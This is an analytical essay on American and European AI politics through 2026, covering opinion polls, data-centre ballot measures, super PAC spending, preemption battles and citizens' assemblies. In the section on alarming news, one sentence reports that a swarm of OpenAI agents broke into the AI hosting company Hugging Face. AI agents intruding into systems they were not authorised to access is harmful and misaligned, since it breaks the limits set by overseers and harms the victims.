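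Italy's ChatGPT ban was a small event politically. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate, but there was no mass protest, and determined users could get around the block. ChatGPT was only four months old, so the Italian case is weak evidence of what a ban would do now. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026, while the share who had used it for research rose from 37% to 51%. A month without ChatGPT would now disrupt far more homework, office work and software.

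### Age checks in Britain

In July 2025 Britain began enforcing the part of its Online Safety Act that requires websites to keep children from seeing pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Adults who wanted to see such material had to prove their age, for example with a face scan, a bank card or a photo of an ID.

People noticed the checks at once. Proton, which sells virtual private networks that make users appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. A petition to repeal the Act passed 500,000 signatures, about one for every hundred adults, and Reform UK promised to repeal it. The government refused to repeal the Act, and the checks remained in place.

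YouGov found that support for the checks fell from about 80% just before they began to 69% just after, and that most people doubted they would work. Such a drop is common when a rule's drawbacks have just become visible. Critics gained a better argument that October, when the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users who had disputed decisions about their age.

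AI companies have begun to add their own checks. In January 2026 OpenAI started estimating ChatGPT users' ages from how they use the service. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or a document. OpenAI also asks organisations to verify their identity before their programmers can use some of its advanced models.

A law that required every chatbot user to show identification would probably meet more resistance than Britain's age checks for pornography. Few people want to protest publicly for easier access to pornography, and protecting children is a popular reason for a rule. Chatbot checks would interrupt people at work, and might be meant to stop a rare misuse that most users cannot imagine committing, such as seeking help with a biological weapon. Requiring identification only for the most dangerous abilities would avoid most of this resistance, because few people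 would ever need to show it.

### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

A government that wants to regulate AI can find some support in American opinion polls. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was moving too fast. About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

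Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults taken in the same week, found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The rule would therefore lose a government more votes than it won only if opponents were more than nine times as likely as supporters to change their vote over it.

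Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. Including the words "even if it slows down AI development" in the question therefore doesn't test what they would give up. A real test would name a drawback that people care about, such as higher prices, lost jobs or having to show a passport to use a chatbot. The poll also can't show which risk people had in mind. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

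Polls on halting development are even more sensitive to wording. Common Dreams reports a September survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which more than two-thirds of likely voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. When Quinnipiac offered a choice of four speeds, only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% preferred to slow down. A politician who took the two-thirds figure as a mandate for a pause would probably find that many of those voters wanted something milder.

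The same caution applies to *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey by a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. It found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards and that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But in a Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters also favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

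### A low priority, by every measure

The figure most often compared with these is that 35% of Americans count AI among the most important issues in their vote, against 85% for the economy. It comes from a different AP-NORC survey, of 1,119 adults in the second week of October, which covered adults in general rather than only people who went on to vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) lists the other issues as the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

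The 35% figure is generous, because respondents could name as many issues as they liked. In July, the news company Puck (2026) asked for the single most important issue facing the country, and 2% chose AI while 29% chose the cost of living. Adding second choices raised AI to 4%, still behind the environment at 6%. Other polls found the same top concerns as AP-NORC's. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and Iran as the top issues.

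| Question | AI | Leading concern |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important issues in your vote (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | 85% (economy) |
| A top priority for the next Congress (AP-NORC, October, registered voters) | About 40% (new AI laws) | About 80% (cost of living) |
| Most important issue facing the country (Puck, July) | 2% | 29% (cost of living) |

The second row comes from *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), where new AI laws ranked level with investigating the Trump administration and well below reducing the budget deficit. So AI was not an obscure subject by the autumn, but voters who wanted AI rules usually wanted several other things more.

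Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, either. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Opinion could therefore shift if a party takes up the cause or opposes it.

### Deregulation or experience

In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government should do more to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. Under the thermostatic model, this small rise would be a reaction to deregulation. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, and then pressed for light regulation. In September 2026 he announced that AI companies would police themselves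 through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The public seems to have noticed the general direction of his policy, since 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

But demand was already high while Biden was regulating. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Deregulation cannot explain opinions that people held before it began, and demand has risen only five points since then, so deregulation can explain little of it. The model would also predict some fall in demand after California's law took effect, but this is a poor test because few people have heard of the law.

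People may instead have come to dislike AI through their experience of it. The share of Americans who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, as more people used it. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust fell most among adults under 30, who had become more negative about AI even as they took it up.

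Using AI does not by itself seem to turn people against it, however. An earlier Gallup survey found that 46% of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, against 31% of all adults, though people who trust AI may be more willing to use it. Much of people's experience of AI comes from seeing its effects on others or from expecting it to affect them. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70% said AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. A year earlier, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that people on lower incomes were more inclined to see AI as a threat and people on higher incomes were more inclined to see it as a benefit.

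Alarming news may affect public opinion less than one would expect. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March. The surveys didn't measure how strict people want the rules to be, so they can't settle the question. But growing worry about jobs and daily life looks like the larger influence, because it changed more than the demand for regulation.

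### The revolt over data centres

Public anger has so far fallen mostly on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one of the 41 local measures on data centres that voters in 10 states decided on 3 November 2026. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described the measures as restricting construction in different ways.

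The industry did no better over the year as a whole. By 13 November voters had decided 47 measures, 46 of them limiting data centres (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Opponents used whatever legal tools their towns offered. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled votes for 1 December on two bond issues, of up to $50 billion and $5 billion, to finance a project, after residents submitted 425 signatures against each. Hollis, Maine, planned a vote on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, planned one on banning data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

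Towns where nobody objects to a data centre don't hold a vote on one, so a score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how united the country is. National polls are a better guide, and they also show opposition growing. In September 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. The level of opposition depends on how the question is asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which let people say they were neutral, found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral in a survey that ended in March.

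Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* reports the main reasons for opposition in the March Quinnipiac poll, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the projects for years.

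Residents see these burdens on their monthly bills or from their bedroom windows, while the people who profit usually live elsewhere. The disputes over Ontario's wind farms and the grievances of rural French drivers followed the same pattern. But French drivers and Dutch farmers rebelled against rules, whereas these voters want rules and object to the industry's growth being imposed on them. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress, a high figure for a planning dispute. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address".

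Anger about data centres does not easily transfer to frontier safety rules. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the electricity price has not asked for an independent test of whether a model can help build weapons, and might drop the objection if the company paid for its own power plant. In March 2026 the largest companies promised the White House that they would pay for the electricity their data centres need, but opposition still rose over the next six months. Perhaps people did not believe the promise, or had objections besides their electricity bills.

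## Who organised against AI safety regulation, 2023 to 2026

The opposition to AI safety rules came from a group of investors, executives, researchers and politicians. They began in 2023 with essays and open letters, and two years later they had a campaign fund of more than $100 million. By then their opponents were raising money too. The much larger group of people who voted against data centres in November 2026 wanted more control over the AI industry.

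### Licences and a pause, 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models.

The investor Marc Andreessen replied in June with an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. Andreessen compared sincere believers in an AI catastrophe to the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit if a licence kept competitors out to the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, also accused large companies of stoking fear to get rules that would hurt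 open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it far too early to regulate against machines that nobody knew how to build. Meta published its models for anyone to use, so a licensing system would have threatened its strategy.

No laboratory paused, and Congress passed no licensing law. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government, a much weaker requirement than a licence. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's draft AI Act with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral, advised by a former French digital minister, had lobbied for this. The final act kept the binding rules but exempted most open models from some of them.

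### California's SB 1047, 2024

The first real legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these duties and caused serious harm. The laws that followed in California and New York left out this kind of liability.

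Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, as did Meta, Google, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would harm universities and small companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight other House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

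The bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also mentioned how many leading AI companies were based in the state.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a replacement. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped the liability and audit provisions. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups still disliked it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European agreements instead. Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, though its opponents had already got most of what they wanted when the first bill failed.

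### Washington and the states, 2025

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask who would benefit from them.

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the industry wanted Congress to preempt them by passing a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May the House passed a budget bill of about a thousand pages that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that the ban would have replaced nearly every state law written for AI with "essentially nothing". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban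 was in it.

Once people noticed the proposed ban on state AI regulation, members of both parties opposed it. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did child safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

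A few weeks later the industry's allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wanted light regulation and a single national standard. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act.

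At the end of 2025, the White House tried again to get Congress to block state AI laws, this time through a preemption clause in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. A coalition of technology companies supported the clause. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the failure the White House's second major defeat of the year. Many legislators did not want to ban state laws before a national one existed, because they feared that deepfakes and AI scams would spread unchecked (Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*).

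On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, issuing an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal money for rural internet access from states with "onerous" AI laws. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) explains that the threat covered only the part of a $42.5 billion programme not meant for building networks.

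The order did not stop New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the RAISE Act about a week later, but she first agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

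### Europe postpones its deadlines

European companies had a different problem, because the AI Act was already law. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, to December 2027. The proposal was part of the Omnibus programme, which also weakened environmental laws. Officials said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

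The proposal did not change the start dates of the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had complained mostly about rules that affect thousands of ordinary businesses, while the frontier rules apply to a handful of developers. So the European delay is stronger evidence of organised pressure against AI regulation in general than of opposition to frontier safety rules.

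### The case against the rules

The opponents' most practical argument concerns open models. If the law holds a company liable for misuse of the models it publishes, the company may stop publishing them, and the universities and small firms that build on them would lose them. Exempting small developers does not solve this, because they depend on the large companies' models. The argument was strong against SB 1047, which included liability and a shutdown duty, though amendments limited both for copies outside the developer's control. It has much less force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require large companies to publish documents and report incidents.

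Companies also say they cannot follow 50 sets of state rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports the industry's argument that such a patchwork would slow development and give China an advantage. The patchwork is small so far for frontier safety. Bullock describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, although Illinois will also require outside audits. He favours safety rules but agrees with the industry that the federal government should take the lead, because no state has the staff or legal powers to supervise such companies properly. The disagreement is over what should happen to state laws until Congress legislates, and how many of them a national law should override.

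The argument that regulation would help China is much stronger against some rules than others. A long pause by American laboratories alone could let Chinese ones catch up or overtake them. Requiring laboratories to publish a safety plan and report accidents would take some staff time, but that seems unlikely to decide a race between countries.

In 2023 opponents could fairly say that the risks were speculative, since no model had come close to causing a disaster. That argument has become harder to make. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities, and Bullock describes how this changed the views of officials who had dismissed such risks for months. In June the administration used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the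 public altogether. An administration that had opposed regulation thus imposed something close to a licence, without a hearing for the company or a law designed for the purpose. The risk of extinction is still a matter of judgment, but governments now have reasons to regulate AI even if they doubt that risk.

The last argument is regulatory capture, the idea that leading laboratories want rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, the investor who led AI policy in the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was still making the case a year later, when he suggested that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

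A licence could work this way, since a company that already had one would gain from every obstacle facing the next applicant. But the theory predicts that the leading laboratories would support regulation, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Laws that exempt companies with revenue below $500 million also do little to keep small rivals out. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in rules that force competitors to do what it already does, which is a good reason to read its proposals carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

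Bullock worries about a different kind of capture. Under the Illinois law, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete to be the most lenient. Safety rules can then become paperwork that costs money and protects nobody. This is a better objection to the laws as written than most of the industry's.

### The safety side's money

Supporters of regulation responded to Leading the Future with a network called Public First, which also had one arm for each party. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind it, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million that could be spent on elections, and some of the company's researchers also donated.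 In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Two other groups focused less on catastrophic risk and more on the power of AI companies. Guardrails Alliance took money from AI industry employees and teachers' and professors' unions, and opposed industry-backed candidates in both parties (Curi 2026, in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a senior member of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacked only Republicans. In October, Gold (2026, in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*) reported that the group had put $2.5 million into advertisements against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas.

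### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, the most in any House primary that year. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted but gained little in policy. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The result is also weak evidence that voters punish supporters of regulation, since the two leading candidates largely agreed about it. It may have deterred some politicians from sponsoring AI bills, which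 was part of the purpose, but there is no way to count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

After that the network lost momentum. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew another $25 million after protests from OpenAI's own staff, and an associate of Ron Conway, a Democratic donor who had helped fund the launch, said Conway regretted giving. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

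Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on safe seats makes a group look effective. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A group can therefore advertise a success rate above 90% while winning just over half of the races its money might have decided.

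### What the spending totals count

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they measure different things.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate races | Sataua, from White's tracker |
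| $72.3 million | AI super PACs on both sides, as filed by 6 November | Gage, from the news site Transformer's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |

About $170 million of the largest figure was cryptocurrency money, which leaves roughly the $79 million figure. The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million is harder to explain, but part of it comes from the trackers' different totals for individual races. For the Senate race in South Carolina, one tracker records $4.8 million in support of the Republican and the other records $3.2 million, which accounts for almost a quarter of the gap.

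These totals exclude the $40 million that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit, money that Leading the Future raised and kept, and the groups that Meta set up for state elections. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in promised funds and ended with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Reports that the industry was spending "hundreds of millions" on the elections probably mixed pledges with spending.

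Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and groups that wanted less spent $27.9 million. The size of the fund behind Leading the Future, the industry's network, had frightened people, but its opponents outspent it by about 60%.

### The general election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races, and all three lost. It spent the most on Darline Graham in South Carolina, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

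Candidates who favoured AI rules did well. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was leaving. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a ban on superintelligent AI, won a Senate seat against a Republican who had about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost.

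Party affiliation explains most of these results. The table counts the general-election candidates whom Gage names as backed by the two main networks, except those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (against strict rules) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First (for stricter rules) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Every Democrat won, whichever side paid for the advertisements, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, had Leading the Future's support and beat a Republican on whom Public First had spent more than three times as much.

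The other two groups had a perfect record, but they could have achieved much the same by picking vulnerable Republicans and spending nothing. They claimed 11 defeats between them, but both had opposed Husted, so they had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. If a Republican in a close race had an 80% chance of losing in such a year, whatever anyone spent, and the races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be about 13%. The true chance is higher, because a national swing moves many races at once.

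The swing does not explain two of the results. Guardrails Alliance's tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, lost even though he was a Democrat in a safe Los Angeles seat. Wiener's seat was also safe for Democrats. But both men ran in districts where many voters already distrusted large technology companies, and Wiener was well known long before he wrote an AI bill.

Anger about AI may have contributed to the national swing. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly attributes Democratic victories to the dispute over data centres, and in an NBC exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, people readily call an issue important when a pollster names it, and AI ranked far below the cost of living in surveys that listed both. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in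 the campaign. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without a planned data centre, as Stokes did with wind turbines in Ontario. Even that would measure the effect of a nearby data centre and show little about safety rules.

### Opposition without crowds

The opposition to AI safety rules was counter-mobilization. Three donations made up $75 million of Leading the Future's roughly $100 million, much as six contributions had paid for almost the whole campaign against the Iowa judges. Companies, trade associations, investors, some academics and the White House also took part. Thousands of programmers and founders who used open models had a sincere grievance, and some signed letters. But nobody marched against SB 1047 or SB 53, and there was no sign that public opinion had shifted against such rules. Wilson's theory predicts this, since the costs of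 the rules fall on a few companies.

The safety side was not a mass movement either. One AI company and a small number of donors supplied most of its money, and ordinary voters turned out in large numbers only against data centres. Politicians would be wrong to treat Public First's advertisements as proof of popular demand for regulation, just as others were wrong to treat Leading the Future's fund as proof of popular resistance to it.

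The opponents did best when a single executive could decide. Newsom vetoed a bill that had passed with large majorities, Trump revoked an executive order, and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act before she signed it. They did worst when many legislators had to vote in public on preemption alone. The House accepted the moratorium as part of a huge budget bill, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously when it voted on it separately. This fits Culpepper's argument that business loses power as public attention grows, but there are too few cases to prove it, and the senators were also defending the powers of their own states.

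### Preemption in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order is still in force, but a president cannot cancel state laws by order, and the Justice Department's task force has not yet won a court ruling against a state AI law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a state law is void where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, and used Colorado's AI Act as its example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

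Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had decided the case, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notifying people. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, though Colorado had already delayed the Act and its governor had doubted it from the start.

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" by the end of the year. The technology industry praised it (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* 2026). The only serious bipartisan attempt came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft offered federal transparency rules, outside audits and $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically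 regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock thought it the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it, because no court had interpreted that phrase and judges might use it to strike down far more than the three frontier safety laws. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* 2026).

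The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas, risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* 2026). One of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Scott Peters, had signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Eleven other AI bills and drafts had passed through committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

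Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although Trump can still veto what they pass. On 19 November Trahan proposed to rewrite the bill around "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. That would reverse what the industry had sought since 2025, because the strictest state would still set the standard for every company that operates there. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter. If Congress required companies to report every serious incident within 72 hours, California's law would be stricter when lives are in immediate danger, with a 24-hour deadline, but weaker otherwise, with a 15-day deadline.

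## Citizens' assemblies as a source of legitimacy

Companies, donors and politicians did most of the fighting over AI rules between 2023 and 2026. Before making other hard decisions, governments have sometimes consulted a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot. Supporters hope this will give the decision legitimacy, so that people accept it even if they dislike it.

### How an assembly works

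Organisers invite a large random sample of the population to take part. They then choose members from the volunteers to fill quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, so that the group resembles the country. Some also set quotas for opinion, as Britain's climate assembly did for attitudes to climate change. The members usually meet over several weekends. They question experts and interest groups, talk in small groups with a facilitator who makes sure everyone gets a turn, then draft recommendations and vote on them. The recommendations go to a government or parliament, which is seldom obliged to follow them, and are occasionally put to a referendum.

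An assembly might prevent a backlash by producing a better policy, since its members know what it is like to commute by car or heat an old house. A government might also learn from their objections which measures will cause trouble before it commits to them. People outside the assembly might accept the result because they trust the members as people like themselves.

Some evidence for this last idea comes from Northern Ireland, where 49 people met in 2019 to discuss whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. In a later survey, 1,018 people rated how much the members were like themselves at 6.1 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for politicians. Each extra point for the members was associated with a rise of about 0.6 of a point in willingness to accept their conclusion. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites this research, by Pow and colleagues, as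 evidence that likeness affects acceptance. But respondents answered both questions in the same survey, so those who already liked the idea of an assembly may have been more inclined to see its members as similar to themselves.

### The French convention on climate

In April 2019, after the fuel-tax protests, Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its task was to find ways of cutting French emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that, "without filter", he would submit its proposals to parliament or a referendum, or put them directly into regulations. In return, he wanted proposals that were ready to use.

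*"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes the convention from the notes and surveys of some 30 researchers who watched it. The organisers generated 300,000 telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and chose 190 to fill the quotas for a convention of 150. Some people dropped out and were replaced, so 159 took part in total. They received €84 a day and met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Lawyers turned the participants' ideas into draft legislation. The convention cost €6.7 million.

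The members' political views matched those of the public fairly well, though they cared more about the environment and trusted other people more. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey favoured a higher carbon tax. In the second, economists were explaining the tax when a few members angrily interrupted, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failures. The convention never returned to the tax, and in the final session 57% supported waiting five years before discussing an increase. This gave Macron an early warning that the tax was still politically dangerous, but a few angry members had ended discussion of a measure that many others had supported a few weeks before.

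The members approved 149 proposals and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. Most passed with at least 85% of the vote. Giraudet and colleagues think the voting method partly explains these majorities, because members voted on blocks of related measures and could not reject one without rejecting the rest. Each member had also helped to write only about a fifth of the proposals. The least popular block to pass, which would have lowered the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, got 60%.

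The convention could also ask for referendums. Its members wanted them on two constitutional changes and on a new crime of ecocide (severe damage to the environment), but voted by large majorities against putting their other proposals to the public. Some thought voters would be less "enlightened" than the members had become. Others feared people would use the vote to punish Macron, or dreaded campaigning.

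Macron accepted 146 proposals and rejected three: the lower motorway speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*, 76% of the members had backed the preamble change. He said he had already made a similar mistake over speed limits, referring to the 80 km/h rule on country roads that had angered drivers in 2018. The decision was probably wise, but it broke his promise.

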